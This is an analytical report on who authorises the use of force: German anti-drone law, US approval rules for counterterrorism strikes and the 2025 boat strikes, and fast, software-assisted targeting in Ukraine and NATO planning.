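The amendment also lets soldiers use weapons or other means against a drone to prevent an especially serious accident. The 2005 Act allowed only the minister to order a shoot-down, but the new section doesn't specify who must approve each shot. In effect, the ministry decides whether to send the soldiers, and the armed forces can decide among themselves who fires.

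That helps only if the soldiers are already there when a drone appears, because a request made once it is in view will come too late, however quickly the ministry answers. A state that asks before a summit, or after a week of sightings, could have a team beside the runway in time. The amendment also kept the rule that the federal government decides in emergencies affecting several states, so a group of drones crossing a state border could send the decision back up to the cabinet.

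The police have gained powers too. In September 2026 both houses approved a new Federal Police Act. According to the Bundesrat (2026), the upper house, it allows the federal police to stop drones with electromagnetic pulses, interference with satellite navigation and physical means. Lawmakers added weapons during the bill's passage, and the Act took effect on 28 October, according to *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) in the German civil liberties journal CILIP.

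| Threat over Germany | Who decides to intervene | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner with passengers | Defence ministry at a state's request, or the federal government if several states are affected | Force it off course or make it land, threaten force, fire warning shots |
| Drone that could cause an especially serious accident | The same | The same, and use weapons or other means to stop it |
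| Drone within the federal police's area of responsibility | Federal police | Use electronic or physical means, including weapons |

The law does not provide for shooting down a lone attacker in a light aircraft, like the man over Frankfurt. The court did not object to this on grounds of human dignity, but it struck down the section that allowed it, and the 2026 amendment covers only unmanned aircraft.

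An incident in August 2026 tested these arrangements before the police law was ready. n-tv's *Dobrindt verdoppelt wohl Anti-Drohnen-Einheit der Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that a drone carrying explosives got into the secure area of Leipzig/Halle airport, and that a cargo aircraft had a minor collision with what was probably a second drone. *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary motion by opposition Green politicians, adds that the first drone had hit the wing of a Ukrainian transport plane. Its explosives failed to go off, and the airport's sensors had not detected it.

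They blame what they call a chaos of responsibilities, and want the federal police to take charge of drone defence nationwide, with state police and the armed forces helping in defined cases. An opposition party has reason to make the government look disorganised, and a clear chain of command wouldn't have helped at Leipzig, since no one knew the drone was coming. But their complaint identifies a real problem with speed, because the officer who sees a drone first may have to work out whose drone it is before anyone can stop it.

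Others think the police aren't suited to the job. An expert quoted in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (Volmer, 2026) said the police would be overwhelmed once they faced fibre-optic drones, if not before. The operator steers such a drone through a thin cable, so radio jamming doesn't work and someone has to bring it down physically. If these drones become common over German airports, more of the decisions to engage will involve firing something over a populated area.

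### A laser near El Paso

In the United States, separate agencies can each control part of an engagement, as an episode in February 2026 showed. The FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for ten days, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration said that Mexican drug cartels had flown drones across the border.

Anonymous officials gave a different explanation. In the Texas Tribune (2026), two people said that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, use an anti-drone laser, and that this had led the FAA to close the airspace. An official told NPR (2026) that the border agency had shot down what it believed was a cartel drone. One source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) said that the object was a balloon.

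The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risk to air traffic on 20 February. Officials quoted by the German broadcaster DW said the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. The trade site Aerospace News, relaying another outlet's report, says the military had lent the weapon and a military task force had trained the border agency staff who operated it.

If these accounts are right, the Pentagon delegated authority to use the laser without reaching agreement with the FAA, the agency responsible for the airliners nearby. The FAA wasn't in the military chain of command and couldn't countermand an order to fire, but it could clear the airspace of aircraft that the laser might endanger. At El Paso the FAA needed notice from the military before it used the laser, just as the military had needed information from the FAA on 11 September.

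A similar incident may have happened later. *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, an online encyclopaedia article, describes a closure around Fort Hancock, Texas, after the military reportedly used a laser to bring down one of the border agency's drones. This is weaker evidence than the reports from El Paso, but if the account is accurate, the person with authority to fire didn't know that the target belonged to another part of the same government.

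### What automation does at home

Automation in homeland air defence began with detection. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes SAGE, a computer network that the United States introduced in the late 1950s against Soviet bombers. It combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators ordered those defences to engage. Later versions could send updates to the firing units without a person relaying them. Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, supports autonomous functions in weapons.

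Software can thus affect a decision well before anyone considers firing. On 11 September radar kept detecting American 77, the aircraft that hit the Pentagon, after the hijackers switched off its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers. But partly because of how the software processed the data, the radar track didn't appear on the responsible controllers' screens for more than eight minutes. When it reappeared, they were looking in the wrong direction or had stopped looking, so no commander knew there was an aircraft to engage.

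The German amendment provides for soldiers to lend the police equipment for detecting and stopping drones. It gives the armed forces the power to use weapons and doesn't mention automatic engagement. With two and a half minutes or less to act, they will face pressure to automate at least the identification. Von Notz and colleagues want every legally sold drone to broadcast its position, purpose and operator so that the authorities can identify unauthorised drones. A hobbyist's drone with a faulty transmitter would look much like an attacker's, and someone would still have to decide whether to shoot at it.

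## Who decides in low-intensity operations?

Analysts tracking a suspected terrorist often have weeks to ask a general or a president for permission to strike, whereas a soldier guarding a runway may have two minutes to stop a drone. For much of the period since 2001, American commanders were required to get such permission. Most of the public evidence about these strikes is American, because journalists obtained some of the US rules through leaks and the government released redacted copies of others.

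### Why approval moved up

Early in the war in Afghanistan, US forces could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command, David Deptula recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led the air operations, blames restrictive rules for the missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died because Omar got away. Gersten, who ran the drone cell that night, blames a lawyer's opinion about the bystanders. Both accounts are recollections by airmen who think the strike should have gone ahead.

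Later campaigns against terrorist groups had so few targets that very senior people, even a president, could consider each one. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, an article based on leaked slides from a Pentagon study, reports 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia at the end of June 2012.

The targets were also individual people, who are harder to identify than tanks. Analysts had to watch and listen for a long time to be sure they had the right man. After weeks of this work, a few more days' delay for review matters little unless he is about to disappear.

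Decisions to strike also moved to higher levels for political reasons. The United States was not at war with Yemen or Somalia, so a strike in either country could damage relations with its government even if it hit the right person. Some of the people killed were US citizens. In 2011 a CIA drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher linked to al-Qaeda. Two weeks later a military strike killed his 16-year-old son, who was having dinner with his cousins. One anonymous official called the son's death "an outrageous mistake".

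### Two approvals in Yemen and Somalia

The slides describe the two-stage process that the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which coordinates the US military's elite special forces, used in 2011 and 2012 to get permission to kill someone.

The first put a person on the list. A JSOC task force summarised the intelligence about them on a "baseball card" and sent it to the regional headquarters (Central Command for Yemen, Africa Command for Somalia). The file then went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense, the president's cabinet-level security advisers and their deputies, and finally the president.

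The second stage was permission for the strike itself. JSOC had 60 days to carry it out and needed the agreement of the regional headquarters, the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country. The local government was also supposed to agree. According to one slide, a single disagreement was enough to stop the process ("One Disagrees = STOP").

CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes the same process as one in which seven decision-makers, including the president, gave approval before a strike. But according to The Intercept's reading of the slides, President Obama approved each target rather than each strike. He might therefore have approved an ordinary target almost two months before anyone fired.

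A former special operations officer said that analysts had to rebuild the whole case if the 60-day permission expired, which could create pressure to shoot before it did.

Local consent was also weaker than the slide suggests. A former Yemeni official said the Americans almost never coordinated strikes with President Saleh, who left office in 2012. PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List* describes a looser system under Saleh, in which commanders in the region held the authority for strikes in Yemen. In Somalia, once the White House had approved the overall mission, the CIA or JSOC needed only several confirmations of the target's location.

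The chain didn't cover all the killings either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiles reports of such strikes, counted at least 54 US attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012. They killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians, while the list had 16 names on it. The CIA carried out some of the strikes and reportedly had its own list. Obama had also approved some strikes on unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious. In September 2012, one strike in Yemen killed 12 civilians, including three children and a pregnant woman, and no alleged militants.

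### "Near certainty" and the rules that followed

Obama announced stricter rules in May 2013. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) allowed a strike only if there was near certainty that the target was present and that non-combatants would not be injured or killed. Officials also had to conclude that capture wasn't feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option remained. JSOC's earlier rules had required near certainty about the target, based on two kinds of intelligence, but only a low estimate of civilian harm.

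Under the 2013 rules, the president decided on each agency's plan of operations, but not on every target. The head of an agency could then approve killing a person the agency had proposed as a target, provided the other cabinet-level officials agreed unanimously and the president knew. The agency head could not delegate this decision. The president made the decision himself if the officials disagreed, if the target was an American, or if an agency wanted to depart from its plan to catch a fleeting target.

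The written rules of 2013 therefore required less presidential involvement for an undisputed target than the process in the leaked slides, even though the standard for a strike had become stricter. In practice, the president's involvement may have grown, since the White House reportedly tightened its control over individual strikes in Yemen later that year. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) found no substantial difference between the two processes overall. The new rules did add a yearly review of everyone on the list.

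President Trump replaced these rules in his first term. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), an agency could propose a whole campaign, and had to state in its proposal who could approve the operations within it. The president still had to approve some proposals, such as those against a terrorist group he had not already cleared for attack. The standard remained near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but a proposal could include exceptions.

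The Biden administration moved decisions back to the president. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, partly declassified in 2023, requires the president's approval for each country's plan, every named target and every exception to the standards. A defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of those from Obama's second term. But Biden's were stricter on named targets, because agency heads could no longer approve a target even when no one disputed it.

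US policy on who approves strikes changed again in February 2025. On 1 February, the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth Statement on U.S. Africa Command Strikes* (2025) announced an attack on Islamic State in Somalia "at President Trump's direction". Ten days later, Hegseth met Africa Command's leaders in Germany and signed a directive that loosened White House oversight, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump quietly rolls back restrictions on US airstrikes*. Hegseth shared CBS News's report of the change and commented that it was correct.

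An official told Riley Ceder of Military Times that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the government had already designated the target as terrorist. Political leaders now decided which groups could be targeted instead of approving strikes on individual people. Al Arabiya's *Emerging al Shabaab Houthi axis a heightened terrorist threat* (2025) reports that General Michael Langley, the head of Africa Command, told senators he could now hit al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, "hard". Officials quoted in The War Zone's *Rapid strike on smuggling ship off Africa highlights increased authorities* said the delegation had allowed a quick attack on a vessel that Africa Command says was carrying weapons to the group.

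| Rules | Who could approve a named target | Standard for civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen and Somalia, 2011–2012 | President | Low estimate |
| Obama, 2013 | Agency head if all agreed, otherwise the president | Near certainty of none |
| Trump, 2017 | Level set in each proposal | Near certainty of none, with possible exceptions |
| Biden | President | Near certainty of none, unless the president approved an exception |
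| Trump, 2025 | Senior commanders, for designated groups | Unclear |

A senior defence official told CBS News that the 2025 change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also made flawed decisions and civilian deaths more likely. In the same month, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". The dismissals matter more if commanders no longer need the agreement of the ambassador and the White House, because the military lawyer may then be the main person left to object.

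### Strikes that never needed the White House

Even the strictest of these rules left two ways for a commander to strike without asking the president.

One exception was self-defence. Africa Command distinguishes deliberate strikes from defensive ones, which its own headquarters typically authorises when American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger. An official told DefenseScoop (2025) that partner forces under attack can request a defensive strike. The Biden memorandum also exempted the defence of foreign partners, including against imminent attacks. If militants ambushed a Somali patrol that the United States supported, Africa Command could therefore bomb them without compiling a file, adding them to a target list or getting the president's approval.

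The other way was to change the legal label of the place. Both the Obama and Biden rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and the president decided which areas those were, so one decision about a region could replace many decisions about individual people. In 2017 the White House gave southern Somalia this label for 180 days, which gave Africa Command more authority to conduct airstrikes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. General Thomas Waldhauser, then the head of Africa Command, had asked for more authority so he could hit targets faster.

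### Iraq and Syria

The war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was busier than the campaigns in Yemen and Somalia, and authority moved to lower-level commanders as the war went on. By 2016 the task force commander or his deputy could decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike, a decision previously made by the head of Central Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. A coalition spokesman called the change "incremental". A Pentagon spokesman said delegation made the force faster but left its standards for protecting civilians unchanged.

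In April 2016, however, officials told Tom Vanden Brook of USA Today that the rules now permitted strikes with a probability of ten civilian casualties in several areas, whereas earlier they had allowed civilian casualties only in limited cases. The Pentagon's statement holds if "standards" means how carefully analysts studied a target, but it is harder to accept if the word means how many civilians a commander could put at risk.

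By March 2017 a brigadier general was approving strikes in Mosul, so at least some engagement authority was held well below Central Command. This doesn't establish how many expected casualties he could accept. The strike there that killed more than 100 civilians is poor evidence about the effects of delegation, because the gap in surveillance would have misled a more senior general too. The fighting had also moved into a crowded city by then, so civilian deaths could have risen whoever approved the strikes.

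### Did "near certainty" save lives in Pakistan?

In *Double Standards* (2021), Raman, Lushenko and Kreps tried to measure the effect of the stricter standard. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of US drone strikes in Pakistan and took the midpoint between its low and high estimates of civilian deaths.

Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend line to the months before a policy began and another to the months after. If deaths suddenly dropped from a steady trend when the policy began, the size of the drop is the estimated effect.

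The study sets the starting point at July 2011, almost two years before Obama's announcement. Former officials had told the researchers that agencies were already applying the standard by then, and a statistical test found a break in the data at about that time.

| Monthly averages in Pakistan | Before July 2011 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 11.9 | 1.7 |
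| Share of the dead who were combatants | 69% | 95% |

In the main model, civilian deaths dropped by about 12 a month, or two per strike, and the share of combatants among the dead rose by about 20 percentage points. A separate simulation estimated that 320 civilian deaths were avoided.

The fall in civilian deaths is large, and fewer strikes explain only a small part of it, because the study's totals work out at 2.3 civilian deaths per strike before July 2011 and 0.5 afterwards. The cause of the fall is less certain. By a common convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. In the study's most cautious calculation, the figure for the three main results is 7 to 10 per cent, or 14 to 23 per cent when the model covers four years on each side. Placing the starting point at a break already visible in the data also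 makes a sudden drop easier to find. A smaller problem is that the text gives 351 strikes, while the table of results adds up to 430.

Raman and colleagues had no comparison group either, because they lacked suitable data from Afghanistan. Anything else that changed in mid-2011 could look like an effect of the policy. US forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, at the start of the period to which the researchers date the break using their test. The researchers acknowledge that the most dangerous leaders were dead by then and that the remaining ones may have changed their habits. They think this is unlikely to explain the drop, since neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed suddenly.

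The study also can't separate the effect of a stricter standard from that of higher-level approval. According to the study, the policy brought closer scrutiny of intelligence, casualty estimates and legal advice, as well as extra layers of review and a final decision by policymakers. The model treats all of this as one change and has no data on who approved each strike. The study attributes the results to political scrutiny, but they might have been the same if local commanders had applied the same strict standard themselves.

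A better test would compare strikes approved at different levels under the same standard. The 2017 rules came close to allowing this, because they kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed while allowing approval at lower levels. But they also made it easier to attack people who weren't on a list of named targets, which would complicate the comparison.

### Restraint and delay

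The argument for central approval is that it brings in people who would see different problems with a strike. An ambassador thinks about the local government, a CIA station chief about sources, and a president about both the next attack and the next election. Personally approving a target also makes it harder for a president to blame a military officer afterwards. A response to the leaked slides in Lawfare, a US website on national security law, argues that they show a deliberate process with robust political accountability.

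But another level of approval helps only if the person approving can learn something new. In January 2015, a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. The White House said that near-continuous surveillance had led to near certainty that the hostages were not there.

Critics of central approval complain mainly about delay and lost targets. The official who spoke to Ceder said that commanders found the Biden White House too involved and too slow for targets that might soon move. Deptula says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He attributes this to a rule that they could not attack some targets without complete certainty of zero collateral damage. That is a complaint about the standard, and a captain applying the same rule might also have waited weeks. In both the critics' accounts and the Pakistan study,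 it is hard to separate the effects of senior approval from those of strict standards, because the two tended to occur together.

Pilots can decide not to attack even when the rules of engagement allow it. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot who later became a brigadier general, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings in self-defence. He and his wingman decided not to, without a senior officer having to restrain them, because the bombs might have killed people in nearby houses and the enemy fire wasn't doing much damage. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

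General Stanley McChrystal tried to encourage such choices in Afghanistan with an award for "courageous restraint". Raman and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that the initiative protected more civilians but led to more American casualties, and soon failed. Restraint by the people closest to the fighting avoids the delay but may put them at greater risk.

### The boats

The United States used the new delegation for a different purpose in its campaign against alleged drug smugglers. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean near Venezuela, then struck it again after two people survived the first strike. Together, the strikes killed 11 people.

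Hegseth authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes, according to a White House statement quoted in Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*. Bradley commanded JSOC at the time. Hegseth says in Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike* that he saw no survivors, "didn't stick around" after the first strike, and left an admiral in charge with "complete authority" to order the second. Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Bradley asked JSOC's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, for advice before ordering the second strike.

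According to the official account, Hegseth authorised the operation and Bradley decided on the second strike himself. But the Washington Post reported, according to Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack*, that Hegseth had issued a directive to "kill everybody" and that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. Hegseth denies this. If the Post is right, Hegseth made the most important decision before the first strike, and Bradley was only carrying it out.

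Trump said that he wouldn't have wanted a second strike and that he had little information about it because "I rely on Pete", his defense secretary. The defense secretary attributed the decision to Admiral Bradley. Democrats in Congress demanded the full video and written records of the orders. Republicans, who controlled the national security committees, promised a thorough review but had not publicly asked for those records by the time Bradley gave lawmakers a classified briefing. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who attended the briefing, said the two survivors were in clear distress on a wrecked boat with no means of moving.

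The first legal dispute is whether there was a war. In January 2025 Trump signed an order designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Ceder pointed out the following month that, under the new approval rules, this designation allowed military leaders to fire on the cartels through a shorter chain of command. The administration went further and claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels, which would let US forces attack their members without waiting for an immediate threat.

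Michael Schmitt, a former Air Force lawyer, disagrees in TRT World's *Is US second strike on Venezuelan boat survivors lawful?*. He says an armed conflict requires sustained violence against the state, such as the FARC guerrillas' war in Colombia, and selling drugs doesn't qualify. Without an armed conflict, US forces could kill only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls premeditated killing outside armed conflict murder. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former national security official, doubts that an international court will ever rule on whether there was an armed conflict.

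Schmitt thinks the second strike was unlawful whether the law of war or peacetime law applied. The law of war forbids an order to leave no survivors, and peacetime law would have required an imminent threat, which he says two people clinging to a boat did not pose. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House says Bradley acted lawfully, in self-defence, to make sure the boat was destroyed. After some later strikes, US forces searched for survivors, and in one case they rescued two.

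The campaign continued and had killed at least 240 people by November 2026, when Hegseth responded to calls for his impeachment by again insisting that the strikes were legal (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*).

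## Who decides in high-intensity war?

Admiral Bradley had time to ask a lawyer before he ordered the second strike on the boat. Commanders in a large war often lack that time because there are so many targets, and no president or theatre commander could consider each one. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said his forces used a battle-management system called Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, according to the defence publisher Janes. That is a wartime government's own count, but even half as many would mean a destroyed target every 86 seconds.

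### Volume, movement and broken communications

Hart writes that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in 2011 over Libya, a fairly weak state. He expects hundreds a day in a war with an equally strong opponent. The difficulty was partly a shortage of aircraft. NATO also has few targeting staff, because they need formal training and accreditation. Its systems move data too slowly, and its members have different laws and policies.

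Delegation only partly solves this. If a brigade commander may approve strikes but has nobody trained to check the targets, the queue moves from the corps to the brigade. Hart therefore wants automation to raise NATO's capacity more than tenfold with the same number of people. Ten times the Libyan figure is 200 to 300 targets a day, which barely reaches the hundreds he expects.

Tollast and colleagues illustrate where the targets would come from. The head of the British Army wants a brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. One such army recently had 170 drone crews. At full strength, the headquarters of such an army and its divisions and support units would add at least 40 to 45 potential targets, and its air defences would add dozens more. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If each target took 20 minutes to review, the day's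 reviews would require 125 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

Most of these targets would also move and hide once the fighting began. A strike that staff had planned a week earlier might be aimed at an empty field, so more targeting would be dynamic, with less time for approval.

The third pressure is the loss of communications. In Iraq and Afghanistan, aircraft often sent what they collected to analysts on another continent, who returned finished intelligence to the theatre. Hart points out that this depended on safe skies, working satellites and secure networks. Russia could destroy a headquarters or jam its links, and a unit might switch off its own radios to avoid detection. Hart imagines a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish ground troops in the Baltic who lose contact with headquarters and have to find and attack targets together. The corvette's captain would need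 to know beforehand what she is authorised to attack.

### What Britain would have to change

Tollast and colleagues write that British commanders and ministers became closely involved in strike decisions during counter-terrorism operations, when planning could take weeks or months. In a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders in the field would have to decide most strikes, especially those on targets that appear unexpectedly.

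Some of those commanders will cause serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy to escalate, whether or not they mean to. Ministers would bear the political consequences of actions they didn't control. Tollast and colleagues think that existing procedures for engagement authority can cope with this, and that the harder problem is culture. Ministers must either accept more risk or set more precise limits. For example, a captain who must refer any strike within 500 metres of a hospital to her superiors knows when to call them, but an instruction to minimise civilian harm gives her little help.

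This is a forecast about a hypothetical war with Russia. The paper's four sponsors, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, sell technology to armed forces and could profit if European armies buy digital targeting systems. RUSI says it kept its independence, and the paper criticises some claims made for these systems. British officials had listed as a principle that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that checks add steps, so they cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

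Several practitioners said they doubted the need for such rigorous checks, since Britain's enemies don't feel bound by the same rules. Such doubts matter more if authority moves down the chain of command, because fewer people above the commander can object.

Britain's main plan for faster targeting is the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect the sensors, decision-makers and weapons of all its services. The government promised a first usable version by the end of 2026 and full capability a year later. But RUSI's 2025 commentary *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* points out that dedicated funding starts only in 2027 and that there are no clear measures of success. The command responsible for results also has limited power to make the army, navy and air force cooperate. Even if the web works, someone will still have to decide what junior officers may approve when using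 it.

### How Ukrainian units find and approve targets

Ukraine has been making these decisions in combat since 2022. The Delta software began with volunteers trying to help artillery crews after 2014. At that time, drone reports travelled through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. One of Delta's founders said the army resisted the software for years, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026).

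The system is now a shared map with evidence attached to each symbol. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how it works. Software called Avengers scans drone video and flags probable vehicles. A person looks at the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". The label then appears on the map with the location, time, image and name of the person who reported it. Nearby crews can see it at once and ask that person questions by secure chat.

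Andreasen says that Ukrainian forces give much of the authority to engage targets to the lowest level able to act. The commander responsible for an area can attack a valid target there with any available weapon, or delegate that authority in advance. Higher commanders set priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and can redirect the effort, but reports don't need to pass through them.

Who decides depends on the weapon. For short-range drones, a duty officer in a regiment's command post can make the decision. Méheut and Konovalova watched officers of the First Separate Assault Regiment spot a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered his coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. When the first missed, the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units so they could try. Méheut and Konovalova describe no request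 to a higher headquarters, though the regiment's commander was in the same bunker and could presumably have intervened.

Artillery units use a part of Delta called Target Hub. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* says that users can create a target on the map and assign it to a unit. Before this, soldiers of Ukraine's 8th Corps had to send a written report up the chain and wait for a decision, which sometimes took up to three days. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) relays the corps' claim that the process now takes minutes. The corps is promoting its own system, and its claim compares the slowest old cases with ordinary new ones. An officer in another corps, Khartiia, described a smaller improvement to Méheut and Konovalova. The first shells used to be fired at least 20 minutes after an enemy position was reported, and are now fired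 within three to five.

Neither corps says which rank approves an artillery mission. Target Hub shows which units are available, and a command post then sends one of them the order, so the gun crew doesn't pick its own target from the map. A faster response doesn't prove that authority has moved to a lower rank, because a colonel who approves every mission can do it much sooner if nobody has to write a report or read coordinates over the radio.

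Public accounts give the least detail about who approves individual long-range strikes. In the best-known operation, in June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked five bomber bases with drones it had hidden inside Russia. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS based on interviews in Ukraine, describes central planning behind the development of precise long-range strikes. Both suggest that decisions are made well above brigade level, but they don't show who approved each target.

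Janes reported that Kropyva, another popular program of this kind, was also in use when Shmyhal ordered Delta for all levels of the armed forces. A third program, GIS Arta, became known early in the war for matching requests for artillery fire to nearby guns. Neither Andreasen nor Méheut and Konovalova mention it, so its present role is unclear.

Better software hasn't ended the habit of leaving decisions to senior officers. Military insiders told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's army can still be top-heavy and that junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. This seems to contradict Andreasen, but brigades often work quite independently, and a confident commander may delegate far more than a nervous one in the next sector.

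Andreasen, who wants the US Army to license Delta, offers a training exercise in Germany as evidence that the Ukrainian approach works. A platoon-sized Ukrainian group, normally a few dozen people, stopped an American armoured brigade. The American crews often saw parts of the fight, but their information didn't reach the rest of the brigade fast enough. The exercise doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the Ukrainians also had more combat experience, specialised drone crews and better-connected software.

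### Counterfire

Counterfire is an attack on enemy artillery, in response to its shells or before it can fire. It is the clearest case for fast approval at a low level. A howitzer is a military object whatever its crew is doing, radar can locate scores of guns at long range, and delay gives the enemy crew time to fire again or leave.

The earlier model of a target that might leave at any minute shows how an extra approval can reduce the chance of hitting it. Suppose a gun crew stays in one place for ten minutes on average (an invented figure). The chance that the gun is still there after *t* minutes is then e^(−t/10).

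| Time from report to first shells | Chance the gun is still there |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes (Khartiia before) | 14% |
| 3 to 5 minutes (Khartiia now) | 61 to 74% |
| 13 to 15 minutes (now, plus a ten-minute call to a higher headquarters) | 22 to 27% |

A ten-minute call would therefore undo most of Khartiia's gain, and a gun that escapes can keep killing the soldiers who reported it.

It is difficult to fit legal judgement into those few minutes. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that General Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, raised the problem at a conference on the law of future war. Neither he nor the speakers after him seemed to have an answer.

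Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas National Guard and a law student, attempts one in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). She considers three systems that help American commanders with counterfire. Maven Smart System combines and analyses data from many sources, TITAN does similar work for intelligence and targeting units, and ASTARTE builds a picture of the airspace. None of them fires a weapon. She tests them against the Pentagon's law of war manual and assumes their developers have met the department's rules.

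Ezekannagha argues that enemy artillery is always a military objective, so the usual doubt is whether the gun is still where the system places it. Commanders can make part of the judgement about civilian harm in advance by writing guidance that matches the type of fire to the type of target. She sees the greatest legal risk when an officer who receives a recommendation assumes this judgement is already complete.

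The law also requires an officer to assess the available information in good faith. It doesn't require perfect knowledge, and others must not judge the decision by what they learned later. But AI makes more information available within a few minutes, so Ezekannagha asks whether an officer who can't use the system, or ignores it, still meets the requirement. She thinks commanders must at least learn how the system works, though they needn't accept every recommendation.

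The law expects more care when there is more time. A battery under fire may act on incomplete information if its commander judges that information in good faith. A battery that spends the morning looking for guns that haven't fired yet has time to check their surroundings, and the law expects it to.

The manual lets subordinates make these decisions unless a superior has said otherwise. Ezekannagha argues that better information may allow commanders to delegate more, but warns them against leaving the decision to whoever is running the software. Operators must be able to change the proposed fire order, including how much force it uses, and must know enough about weapons to judge it. If they can only accept the order as it stands, she argues, the system in effect makes the legal judgement even though a person formally approves the attack.

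She also wants units to specify who may change the software's no-strike list and its limits on civilian harm. This matters a great deal for engagement authority because a major who changes a limit in the morning may affect fifty fire missions by evening, while the lieutenant who approves each mission sees only the result.

The analysis shows how fast counterfire could be lawful, but offers no evidence of how often these systems are wrong or how often operators correct them. Its case is also strongest in open country, because radar can locate a gun without revealing that families are sheltering in the building beside it. Tollast and colleagues expect much more difficulty in populated areas, where many units will need the same few drones to check what the radar has found. A commander could therefore approve counterfire in advance across open farmland, but require a drone to look first near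 a town.

### Decisions that stay at the top

A howitzer and a bomber base are both military targets, but attacking the base could affect whether Russia uses nuclear weapons, so Hart's "command rheostat" would have senior leaders decide whether to attack it. A brigade commander can judge the threat from a nearby artillery battery, but has no special knowledge of how Russia would interpret a strike on its bombers.

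Ukraine's experience complicates the nuclear argument. On the day Ukraine first fired American ATACMS missiles into Russian territory, President Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine that lowered the threshold for use. According to HCSS, Russia has responded to deep strikes mostly with rhetoric and limited retaliation. Ukraine's 2025 attack on the bomber bases damaged or destroyed around 10 to 20 aircraft by American and independent estimates, and up to 41 by Ukraine's, but didn't lead to nuclear use. This is evidence that some warnings were bluffs, but it doesn't show that the next one will be. Russia might also have reacted differently if junior officers had been choosing such targets without political control.

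Foreign governments held part of the authority over these strikes. Ukraine needed American permission to fire ATACMS into Russia, and British and French permission to use the cruise missiles those countries supplied. It has since built its own long-range weapons, including a cruise missile with a reported range of 3,000 kilometres, and can use them without foreign approval. Authorities in Kyiv, rather than battalion commanders, decide whether to fire them.

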